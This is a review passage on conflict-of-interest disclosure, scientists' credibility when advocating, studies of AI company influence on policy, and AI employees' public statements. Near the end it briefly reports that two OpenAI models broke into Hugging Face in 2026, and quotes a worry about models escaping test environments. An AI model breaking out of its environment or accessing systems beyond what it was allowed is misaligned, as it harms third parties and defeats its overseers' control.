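Some laboratory results are more encouraging. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reviewed the disagreement and argued that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Outside the laboratory, advisers are more often biased without knowing it, and listeners have little reason to discount advice from someone who seems sincere. But Cain helped run the experiments that found that disclosure backfired,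 so he had already taken a side in the dispute. Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, recommends involving an outside party in the disclosure and encouraging people to deliberate before they act on the advice.

### How doctors read funding statements

Doctors reading trial reports are a closer match for officials than members of the public guessing the value of coins in a jar, because officials also weigh expert claims as part of their job. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues gave 269 American specialists in internal medicine summaries of trials of three invented drugs. They randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and what the summary disclosed about funding. The doctors were less willing to believe or act on a trial with industry funding, and Medical Xpress (2012) quotes Kesselheim as saying that they downgraded high-quality and low-quality studies alike.

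His team thought this was a mistake. They wrote that a trial's rigour, "not its funding disclosure, should be a primary determinant of its credibility", according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health law centre at Harvard. But the Cochrane evidence supports the doctors, because a doctor who looked only at rigour would miss any bias from the sponsor's choice of comparison or from results it had withheld. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) also sided with them.

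The same commentary notes that the doctors knew the trials were invented and that the study was about funding. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (2019), the Dutch researchers Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues told psychiatrists only that they wanted to know how psychiatrists evaluate research. The 395 who completed the survey rated a fictitious trial's credibility at 4.64 out of 10 when the summary disclosed industry funding and 4.76 when it didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. But when asked directly whether a drug company can influence a study's results, the same psychiatrists agreed strongly, averaging 8.0 out of 10. A trial with general practitioners, *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, found no evidence of a large effect on their confidence in the conclusions either.

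The studies vary in country, specialty and wording, so the vaguer purpose may not explain why their results differ. Still, the Dutch result suggests a risk that officials will agree in general that AI companies shape their research but forget to apply this to a particular document.

### What scientists lose by advocating

Safety researchers who think a law is necessary often worry that saying so will damage their credibility. John Kotcher and colleagues tested this in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017). They recruited 1,235 Americans online, according to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, and showed them a biography of an invented climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post in which he advertised an interview. In some versions Wilson described new evidence or the risks and benefits of several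 policies. In others he urged action without saying what kind, called for lower carbon emissions from coal-fired power plants, or called for more nuclear power plants.

Only the call for nuclear power lowered Wilson's credibility. One of the experimenters listed several limits of the study in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* Readers saw the post but not the interview, and they rated every version as more scientific than political. Conservatives found Wilson less credible than others did, whether or not he advocated. Wilson was an older white man, and older white men may lose less credibility by advocating. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reports that Simon Donner, a climate scientist who wrote a commentary on the study, warned colleagues not to treat it as permission to say anything at all.

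Advocating nuclear power may have hurt Wilson because it is controversial. Beall, Myers and colleagues tested this in *Controversy matters* (2017) with 2,453 American adults. Each read a newspaper article by Wilson on flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. In one version he only described the dangers. In the others he also made either a mild proposal for legislation to warn the public or a controversial proposal to regulate. For flu, the mild proposal was signs about hand washing in restaurants, and the controversial one was compulsory flu shots for all Americans.

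Proposing compulsory flu shots lowered Wilson's credibility by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale, about a quarter of the standard deviation, a measure of how widely readers' ratings differed. None of his other controversial proposals lowered his credibility, and the one on severe weather raised it by 0.26, so controversy alone does not explain the drop. Mild proposals raised it by 0.28 on severe weather and 0.29 on climate change. Readers' beliefs about Wilson's motives explained part of the effect, above all whether they thought he wanted to serve the public or to persuade it. A programming error labelled the scale's eight buttons from 1 to 7, but every group saw the same labels, so the error is unlikely to have caused the differences between groups.

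Later studies found that scientists lost more credibility when their message was partisan. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, showed 1,700 Americans profiles of invented academics with posts adapted from real tweets. Respondents found strongly Republican scientists 39 per cent less credible than neutral ones, and strongly Democratic scientists 11 per cent less credible. For moderately Republican and moderately Democratic scientists, the losses were 9 and 7 per cent. A second sample of 2,000 gave the same main results. Much of the loss came from respondents who supported the other party. Democrats trusted Democratic scientists about as much as neutral ones, and Republicans generally favoured moderately Republican ones.

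Scientists could lose some readers' trust just by posting about politically charged research. In a further test, Republicans found economists less credible for sharing research that clashed with their own views, even when the economists gave no sign of party loyalty. So a safety researcher who avoids party politics could still lose one party's trust if that party comes to see AI safety as its opponents' cause. The scientists the team surveyed expected a larger loss of credibility than the experiment found, which suggests that some stay silent needlessly.

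Two recent studies disagree about protest, a more confrontational form of advocacy. In Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), *Out of the labs and into the streets*, 2,856 Americans read about a protest against oil and gas drilling. An environmental scientist endorsed the protest in some versions and joined it in others. Joining did not reduce the scientist's credibility, but neither endorsing nor joining increased readers' support for the protesters' policy.

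Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism*, pointed out that this study had no version with a scientist who stayed out of the matter, so it would not have detected a loss common to endorsing and joining. In their own first experiment, 491 Americans read about two scientists, one who attended rallies and lobbied politicians and one who gave public lectures and talked to the media. Participants rated the activist slightly less competent and more hypocritical, but no less persuasive. In the second, 636 people compared a scientist who broke the law in protest with one who only taught and did research. The protester again scored lower, and readers trusted the protester's whole field less. These differences are small, around 0.15 standard deviations in the first experiment. Each participant read both profiles, which highlights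 the contrast in a way that meeting a single researcher would not.

### How an adviser argues for a policy

How scientists give advice may matter as much as whether they take a side. In *The Honest Broker versus the Epistocrat*, Post and Bienzeisler (2024) compared two styles of advice in three German policy disputes, including one over closing schools during the COVID-19 pandemic. The "epistocrat" claimed that science proved a policy right, while the "honest broker" presented a policy option but acknowledged that their own discipline covered only part of the problem. The honest broker style reduced political polarization in trust, mainly by raising trust among people whose political views conflicted with the advice.

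The German version still put forward one policy, so it is closer to Dotson's thoughtful partisan than to Pielke's honest broker, who widens the range of options. A company employee can be a thoughtful partisan. Admitting doubt seems to help more generally. Across five studies with 2,034 participants, Koetke, Schumann and colleagues found that people trusted scientists more if they saw them as intellectually humble, meaning willing to accept that they might be wrong.

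Listeners also trust a message less when it does not match what they were led to expect. Beall and colleagues describe an experiment by Rabinovich, Morton and Birney in which people who believed that climate scientists want to inform put more trust in a purely informative message, while people who believed that the scientists want to persuade put more trust in a persuasive one. An open advocate may therefore lose less trust than a stealth advocate who is found out.

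However, all these experiments measure whether people trust a scientist, not whether that trust is justified. An adviser who wants to mislead can also sound humble, and a company can coach its staff to do so. An official who relied on an adviser's modest manner would be easier to fool than one who asked for the test logs.

### Surveys of trust in scientists

Company researchers belong to a profession that most people trust. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna et al., 2025) reports a survey of 71,922 people, which found that in most countries most people trust scientists and want them more involved in society and policymaking. The average trust score was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. A Pew Research Center survey, cited in *Informal Education is Essential to Physics* (2025), found that 76 per cent of US adults trusted scientists to act in the public's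 best interest, including 88 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans.

People are less sure about scientists taking part in policy debates. Thürmer and colleagues cite a survey in which 51 per cent of Americans, including 67 per cent of Democrats and 35 per cent of Republicans, said that scientists should take an active role. A legislator may therefore represent voters who trust a researcher's findings but would prefer that the researcher stay out of policy debates.

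These surveys asked about scientists in general, but trust varies with a scientist's occupation and employer. In *Political ideology and trust in scientists in the USA*, Gligorić, van Kleef and Rutjens (2025) surveyed 7,800 Americans and found that liberals trusted most kinds of scientist more than conservatives did, by a margin that depended on the scientist's occupation. Beall and colleagues cite work by Critchley showing that the public trusted university scientists more than privately funded ones, whom people thought were more interested in personal gain. A frontier developer that applied the 76 per cent figure to its own staff would probably overstate how much the public trusts them.

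*Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, shows that the worry about credibility extends to other scientists as well as the public. Colleagues may doubt an advocate's ability to produce objective work. Officials often ask one expert about another, so a researcher who loses colleagues' respect can also lose influence with officials who never read the advocacy.

### Do officials behave like the volunteers?

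Legislators have advantages over the students in the jar experiments, who stood to lose a few dollars to a stranger. A legislator can question the researcher, send an aide to check, ask a rival expert and remember who was wrong last year. This ought to help, although the students in the first jar experiment did no better in the later rounds, when the experimenters announced the true values. Three rounds of feedback is very little, and officials often get none, because a law seldom produces a clear result before the next one is due.

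Experienced professionals are still swayed by suggested numbers. Cain cites a study in which estate agents' valuations followed an asking price that the experimenters had altered, and another in which judges set bail closest to the prosecutor's figure, which was usually the first they had heard. The estate agent study is stronger evidence, because the judges might have agreed with the prosecutors. A researcher who is the first to tell a committee how large a model must be for a law to apply may set the range for the rest of the debate.

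Politicians respond to research. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors were willing to pay for the results of policy evaluations, changed their beliefs after reading them and valued larger studies more. In a second experiment, telling mayors about research on reminder letters to taxpayers made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. But the letters were inexpensive and uncontroversial, and the people who described the research had no commercial interest in the policy.

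Evidence may persuade politicians less when they already hold strong views. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2019) gave information to 954 Danish politicians and found that their prior attitudes distorted how they interpreted it. Giving them more evidence increased the distortion. An official who wants light regulation might therefore leave a long and balanced briefing on AI risks more confident in that view.

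Professional audiences' trust in scientists also depends on their own politics. The 135 journalists whom Alabrese and colleagues tested rated Republican scientists 33 per cent less credible than neutral ones, but Democratic scientists only 5 per cent less, probably because many of the journalists were liberal. A committee's members and staff are chosen partly for their politics, so the average response of a representative sample of the public may not predict how a particular committee will respond.

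The findings about advisers probably carry over better than those about listeners, because a company researcher has a larger stake than a student's $5.50 and the same reasons to exaggerate, or to feel freer to do so after declaring the stake. But a researcher also has a career at risk, and Deck and Tracy's result on reputation comes from a short game among strangers. A more direct test would be to give legislative staff the same summary of an AI model's test results, randomly attribute it to a company or a university, disclose shareholdings to only some of them, and compare their recommendations.

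## Studies of company influence on AI policy

Experiments show how advisers behave when someone else sets their incentives, but not how AI companies influence officials in practice. Three studies have examined that more directly, one through interviews with policy experts, one through news reports and one through written comments to US agencies. Their results seem to conflict. Most of the experts did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, but the news study found mechanisms of capture in 89 of 100 articles, and the comment study found that businesses supplied less evidence than other organizations did.

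### What experts said in early 2024

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* One was with a current congressional staffer and one with a former staffer. The others were with academics, researchers and people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. The interviewer showed interviewees a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked what was missing and which ways mattered most in AI at the time.

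| Channel of influence | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Shaping which problems and options officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Taking part directly in policymaking, for example by lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing academics, who then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what officials get to know | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Benefiting from officials' deference to prestigious people or firms | 7 |
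| Media capture | Influencing journalists, who then influence officials | 7 |

The counts reflect what the interviewees believed at the time. An expert who had seen a company shape the agenda once counted the same as one who saw it every week. Showing people a list of tactics probably also raised the numbers, since recognising a tactic is easier than recalling one. The team contacted nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI models, so nobody described the same meetings from the company's side. They chose interviews because most information about industry influence is not public.

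Wei and colleagues define capture much as Carpenter and Moss do. Most interviewees did not think American policy on general-purpose AI was captured, though many worried about how much influence companies already had. They also disagreed about what the public interest was. They named 14 goals for regulation, and only one, preventing harm, came up in more than half of the interviews.

Most interviewees feared that companies would get weak rules or none, whereas public accusations of capture often assume that large developers want strict rules to keep out small rivals. Interviewees mentioned exemptions for particular firms, and rules that would bind the businesses using a model but not the company that made it. One example came from the European Union's AI Act, where companies had pushed for a broad exemption for open-source models and for a higher threshold of computing power, so that fewer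 models would count as advanced. Officials are likely to ask a company's researchers about such thresholds.

### Counting capture in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and political donations to hyping a technology, and looked for them in 100 news articles. They drew 25 of the articles at random from 100 that researchers had shared in a private discussion forum. They found the other 75 by searching Google News for coverage around four events: the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and the final negotiations on the AI Act. They narrowed more than 24,000 results to Reuters stories with certain words in the title, chose 181 of those by hand and sampled 75.

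Two team members read each article separately, marked every mechanism they saw and copied out the passage that supported it. In 21 articles they marked exactly the same mechanisms, and in 35 they had none in common. They then settled their differences by discussion and dropped any mechanism they could not agree on. Counting each remaining mechanism once per article gave 249 instances.

The total therefore depends on how the team defined its categories. One article reported that Mistral, a French AI developer, was working with a German defence start-up, apparently to build closer ties with the German government. One reader labelled this economic coercion of a government and the other did not. The team decided that coercion required an explicit threat, so it dropped the label. A looser definition would have added this instance and perhaps others.

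The choice of articles mattered even more. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the forum articles but only 3 per cent of the Reuters stories. Current and former officials moving to or from industry appeared in 24 per cent of the forum articles and 5 per cent of the Reuters stories. Researchers on the forum had shared the articles because they were about capture, so all 25 contained examples of it, as expected. Reuters mostly reports announcements, lawsuits and speeches, and can report a private meeting only if somebody tells a journalist about it. The list of title words also had an effect, because it had OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek but not Anthropic. A story about Anthropic could be included only if its title contained a listed word, such as "policy" or "CEO".

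Many of the 249 instances would not count as capture under the definition that Wei and colleagues used. Apart from attempts to shape public debate, the most common mechanisms involved breaking or misreading existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. Ignoring copyright law may deserve a large fine, but it does not change the rules. The list also includes governments adopting the industry's framing, which would include a minister who had sincerely concluded that a law was too complicated.

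Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their study describes mechanisms of capture and does not measure its extent. They still urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. They may be right, but a count of mechanisms in news stories cannot show that.

The list is still useful to a company researcher because it shows how ordinary help can look to a critic. It includes meetings with officials that lobbying disclosure laws don't cover, and work on drafting rules without a clear legal mandate. A safety researcher who met informally with a committee's staff and suggested wording for a bill might fit both descriptions, even if the wording was good.

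### What businesses cite in written comments

Tran and colleagues avoided relying on journalists' choices by studying comments submitted to federal agencies. From 208 search results in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, they kept 40 proposals and requests for information that were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response. These had drawn 13,698 comments. The team excluded those shorter than two pages, which were the majority, along with mass mailings and near-duplicates. This left 2,664 comments.

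A language model then extracted the citations. On documents the team had annotated by hand, it found 81 to 90 per cent of the citations, depending on the format, and up to a fifth of what it returned was wrong. The team sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites, and compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length.

| Commenter | Citations compared with a business comment of equal length |
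|---|---|
| University | 2.40 times |
| Civil society organization | 2.32 times |
| Government body | 2.15 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 times |
| Business | 1 |
| Individual | 0.62 times |

A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, mostly websites. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations, which usually speak for businesses, cited legal and government sources much more often than businesses did. Companies may therefore leave the formal argument to their associations. If so, the citation count for businesses understates what industry as a whole submits to an agency.

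The team had expected businesses to cite their own work more than others did, as researchers had found in the food industry, but found no reliable difference. More than half of the 779 commenters examined for self-citation cited themselves at least once, but 38 of the 779 produced 55 per cent of all the self-citations. These were 13 civil society organizations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. The method detects self-citation better in research articles than on websites, so it may have missed more self-citations by businesses than by others.

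About 42 per cent of the research articles that commenters cited were preprints, papers not yet peer reviewed, and the share did not differ reliably between types of commenter. When businesses cited their own research, 64 per cent of the citations were to preprints, compared with 38.5 per cent for universities. Tran and colleagues suggest that others study this pattern, since it comes from only 117 citations by businesses. They also state in their discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research, but their figures contradict this, because businesses' own work made up 16 per cent of the research they cited, compared with 40 per cent for universities.

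Self-citation is an ambiguous sign. For an unreleased model, the developer's tests may be the only ones that exist, and an agency would want the developer to cite them. The agency would also want to know which tests the developer left out, but it cannot learn that from a list of citations.

Using Pielke's roles, Tran and colleagues conclude that civil society groups, which cite many kinds of source, act as honest brokers, and that businesses, which cite few, act as issue advocates. This is the study's weakest conclusion, because they did not record which options each comment favoured. The number of sources is therefore at best a rough guide to a commenter's role. A campaign group could cite 60 sources of every kind in support of a single demand and still be an issue advocate, while a company could act as an honest broker by setting out four options fairly without citing anything.

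Counting citations particularly undervalues the comments that officials most need from a frontier developer. If an engineer described an unpublished test, including its method and result, the description would add nothing to the count. If the developer had posted the test on its own site, a citation to it would probably count as a website, the same category as a news story.

Citing less also does not mean having less influence. Tran and colleagues could not test the effect of comments because many of the proposals have not yet led to a rule. They mention earlier work on other subjects, which found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules, and an analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency may discuss a comment at length mainly to protect the rule in court.

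### How far the three studies really conflict

The findings conflict partly because the studies use different definitions. Wei and colleagues asked whether industry had made policy go wrong, and Birhane and colleagues asked whether an article described a tactic that could make it go wrong, so both could be right about the same month. The studies also cover different periods. Wei and colleagues conducted their interviews in early 2024, a year before President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI, while Birhane and colleagues' news articles run to March 2025. The Reuters stories from early 2025 contained about three mechanisms each, compared with about two in the earlier periods.

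Experts named advocacy in 13 of 17 interviews, while Reuters seldom reported any lobbying. The two sources probably differ because people who work in policy hear about meetings that newspapers never report, although they also hear rumours.

The findings on information still differ. Interviewees named information management as a channel of influence in nine of the 17 interviews, but businesses' comments contained less evidence than other comments did. These findings would conflict if companies could manage information only by supplying a lot of it, as in Wagner's account of overloaded agencies. Both can be true if companies withhold information, as in Dye's model, because their comments would then contain little evidence. The comments are evidence against companies overloading agencies with information, at least in this channel, but not evidence for or against withholding.

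### Who testifies to Congress

Hearings leave a better record than meetings do. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, counting ten of sixteen. The witness list is less lopsided, with 8 of the 17 witnesses at the first five hearings working for technology companies. The total reaches ten only if it includes Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, two professors whom Leach places in both academia and industry.

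The eight industry witnesses were executives and founders, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft. None was a staff safety researcher at a frontier developer. At the sixth hearing, on insiders' perspectives, senators heard from people who had left the companies, including Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board. In this series, senators did not hear from the people then running the companies' safety tests.

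Leach sorted the testimony into themes and found three that industry witnesses stated and senators repeated: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies must lead it. Senators tended to drop the witnesses' caveats. Altman told the first hearing that AI might one day help to cure cancer but that current systems could not do so. At the second hearing, the chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". If this is typical, company researchers should expect officials to remember their findings without the qualifications.

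The evidence that senators took these ideas *from* industry is thinner. Leach quotes a vice president of the chip maker Nvidia and Senator Cory Booker both saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and the Nvidia executive at the third. The largest claim about benefits, that human-level AI could be worth at least 14 quadrillion dollars, came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who has called for a pause in AI development. Optimism about technology was common in Washington long before these companies existed, and selected quotations cannot show which ideas senators learned at the hearings and which they already held.

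### Control of research and arguments from safety

Academics who have no contact with lobbyists may still depend on companies for evidence. According to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, technology companies' research budgets far exceed those of the best-funded university laboratories, and norms for disclosing industry funding are lenient. As Birhane and colleagues summarise it, the paper argues that companies skew findings by publishing internal research selectively, designing biased studies, funding academics, obstructing independent work and choosing collaborators who suit them. The paper does not measure how common these practices are, and it describes the harms as largely unexplored.

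The comparison of written comments may miss some of the industry's influence. The team looked for commenters who cited their own organization's work, but did not trace who had funded the other studies cited. When a university cites a study that a company paid for, the citation counts as the university's evidence.

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies can use safety research to change the law, by directing officials towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. They draw on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who described how people use software to avoid a law or to change it. In one of their examples, a developer promises to take certain precautions if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous capability. The developer then becomes the authority on the tests, and a binding rule seems less necessary.

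Their evidence includes two statements that the science of testing AI is immature. In 2023 OpenAI told the US government it should focus on maturing "nascent" methods of evaluating risk. In 2024 Amodei wrote of California's safety bill SB 1047 that the immaturity of testing "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

Scientists with no stake in a developer share these doubts about testing, and Yew and Judge do not argue that the tests are useless or the statements false. Yew and Judge show that the argument suits the companies, but not that it changed a law. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this is evidence of a motive and a method but not of capture.

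Their paper does identify a step in the argument that officials can easily miss. Suppose a legislator asks whether today's tests are reliable enough to decide which models a company may release, and a company researcher truthfully answers no. Unreliable tests might justify delaying a rule that bans models based on test scores, but they might equally justify requiring developers to report their tests or funding better ones. A researcher who moves straight from "the science is young" to "so do not legislate yet" has added a policy preference to a finding, and the listener may not notice.

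### The dispute over "evidence-based" AI policy

Academics who study AI policy are divided over the same step. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published in 2024 by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others, most of them prominent university researchers, argued that policymakers should have strong evidence of the risks before committing themselves heavily. It proposed four milestones: a classification of risks, research on how much AI adds to each risk compared with existing technology, a classification of possible policies, and a plan matching policies to circumstances.

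In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that requiring strong evidence before regulating AI can prevent that evidence from being gathered. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation and a nutrition label requirement is process regulation. Scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to delay a ban, but they think it is a reason to require the label sooner, because the label produces information. They list 15 process rules for AI, including registering advanced models with the government, assessing risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

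One of their arguments directly concerns safety researchers. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers because the document may later turn up in court. Without a legal duty to document dangers, a developer therefore has a reason to discourage its staff from recording what they find. Such a duty would help, but a duty to report only *known* dangers could give a company a reason not to look for them, which is presumably why the 15 rules also include compulsory risk assessments.

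The two groups agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Bommasani's group also called for a registry, testing and incident reporting, though without specifying what regulators should do about them. They objected to "highly committal" policy, but the process rules are meant to involve little commitment. The remaining disagreement is about cost. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration practically negligible, since it amounts to some extra paperwork for companies the government did not mean to include. They do not estimate the cost of all 15 rules together, which could be considerable for a small developer. To the worry that reporting will lead to stricter rules, they reply that this would happen only if legislators found the reports persuasive, and that a democracy should not protect itself from information.

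They also print three quotations demanding more evidence before anyone acts, one about tobacco from 1965, one about the climate from 1990 and one about SB 1047 from 2024, and invite readers to guess which is which. The quotations are hard to tell apart, but honest and dishonest people ask for more evidence in much the same words, so the exercise cannot show that the critics of SB 1047 were stalling. A better test is how a critic responds to a rule that would produce more evidence, since someone who wants that evidence should welcome the rule.

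Tran and colleagues add that businesses cite little evidence even though the industry calls for evidence-based policy, and suggest that those calls may be a way to delay. But their business category includes every kind of firm that wrote to an agency about AI, and they did not check whether the companies that called for evidence were the ones that failed to cite it.

Both sides agree that readers should know who is paying. After critics noticed that five of its writers had undisclosed company ties, the 2024 article gained a note that several had unlisted affiliations, but the note did not name them. Two of the five, Fei-Fei Li and Percy Liang, also contributed to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which scholars prepared for the state's governor. The report states that its contributors acted independently and did not represent their institutions.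 Such a statement is helpful, but it does not replace a list of company ties.

Bommasani has since argued, in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), that one of the field's largest conferences should lead the work of forming expert consensus. NeurIPS could draw on far more expertise than any group of 17 people. Company influence would remain a problem, because Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organizations with the most papers at the 2023 conference.

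### The private briefing

None of these studies observed a company researcher briefing an official in private. The interviews come closest, but they record other people's impressions of such meetings. The news coding has a category for private meetings, but it can include only those that reached the press. Comments and hearings are public, so participants have a reason to be careful with their words, knowing that rivals and critics will read them.

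Private meetings occasionally become known. According to Techdirt, citing Axios, the Trump administration invited staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to the White House to hear about a new framework for evaluating advanced models. Developers would be able to submit models voluntarily up to 30 days before release, and the administration did not plan to publish the framework. A researcher coding that story could record that a private meeting took place, but could not tell whether anyone from the companies asked for a change or whether the government made one.

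Researchers could learn more from existing methods than they have so far. Freedom-of-information requests can obtain some federal agency records, and Tran and colleagues used one to seek 146 comments that were not publicly available. Similar requests might produce calendars, slides and successive drafts of a rule, which would let researchers compare the text before and after a meeting. However, Congress is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, and slides do not record what people said in the meeting.

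A better study would interview the researcher and the official separately after the same briefing, then compare both accounts with the developer's own test records. The records are needed because the two accounts would still match if the researcher had left out an important result that the official had never heard of.

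## What happened when AI company researchers spoke to governments, 2024 to 2026

Private briefings rarely become public, so the public record of AI company staff advising governments consists mostly of resignations, open letters, hearings and quarrels. Like the tobacco and oil archives, these cases show how advice can go wrong but not how often it does. They also seldom show that advice changed a law, because officials hear from many people at once. If a researcher explains a test result to a committee's staff and they quietly correct a clause in a bill, the briefing leaves no public record. There may have been dozens of useful briefings like that for every public dispute, or hardly any.

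### Two departures over publishing

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years. He had led its policy research, then advised its executives and board on how ready the company and the world were for much more capable AI. He wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that OpenAI had become so prominent, and people reviewed its output from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on every topic he thought important. He considered some limits on publishing reasonable for a company and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's, but they had become too much for him.

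He also wanted to be less biased. He had tried to be impartial but was sure he had not always managed it, and he thought "people are right to question policy ideas coming from industry" because of the financial conflicts of interest. People often dismissed warnings about fast progress as hype when they came from a company, even if the warnings were right. Admitting bias did not serve his interests, which makes the admission easier to believe, but he didn't say which of his recommendations the bias had affected or in which direction.

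Outside OpenAI, Brundage could openly be an issue advocate. He planned to start or join a nonprofit that would combine research with advocacy, and he immediately called on Congress to fund the US AI Safety Institute, the government's own centre for testing models. He gave up his inside access, but thought he could do without it because plenty of information was public and he saw no large gap between the models inside the laboratories and those on sale. That judgement looks worse now. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that one of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 was a research prototype that the company never meant to release.

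Economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025. His farewell message to colleagues described a tension between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which retells a WIRED report. Anonymous sources told WIRED that OpenAI had grown wary of publishing work on economic harms such as job losses. They said it preferred good news, such as a report that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

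OpenAI denied suppressing research. Spokesperson Rob Friedlander said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist. That may be true, but a company can publish more papers while avoiding subjects that embarrass it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects, but that the company was also "an actor in the world", so people expected it to "take agency for the outcomes". His argument is serious, because a company that helps cause a problem ought to do more than describe it. But it also ties the publication of findings to the company's plans, which is close to what Cunningham had complained about.

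The evidence on both sides is thin. Cunningham's words were reported secondhand, and eWeek named no study that OpenAI blocked. He studied the economy rather than safety, although Brundage's complaint suggests that the limits extended beyond economics. If OpenAI does hold back bad news about jobs, officials should not be reassured when they hear none.

Anthropic has faced suspicion despite publishing bad news. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly warned that AI could automate much white-collar work. David Sacks, then the White House's special adviser on AI, accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

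### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of several frontier developers published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories wrote that AI companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

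The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Their statement falls between two of Pielke's roles because they advocated government action, but that action would give officials another option and let them decide later whether to use it.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz quotes an objection to the letter's wording from Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous. Soares complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's models breaking out of their test environments or future machines replacing humanity. Mowshowitz, who strongly supports the letter, thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and right because it let people with different fears sign the same text.

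Individual signatories disagreed about slowing or stopping AI development. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. Another OpenAI employee opposed stopping at all. A legislator can learn from the statement that many insiders want the option of a slowdown, but not how likely they think it is to be needed.

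The signatories were not all safety researchers either. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a copy of the list saved on launch day, which includes a recruiter, an account executive and many software engineers. It has 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories, and the largest groups were from Anthropic (533), OpenAI (330), Google (191) and Meta (62). Mowshowitz reproduces Andrew Trask's estimate, based on LinkedIn profiles, that about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed by that evening, along with 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The programmer Simon Willison later quoted a total of 1,324.

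OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, though officials might have read it as a revolt by employees. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the day after publication that his company had helped to shape the statement's language and that he had discussed with the White House the need to pace AI.

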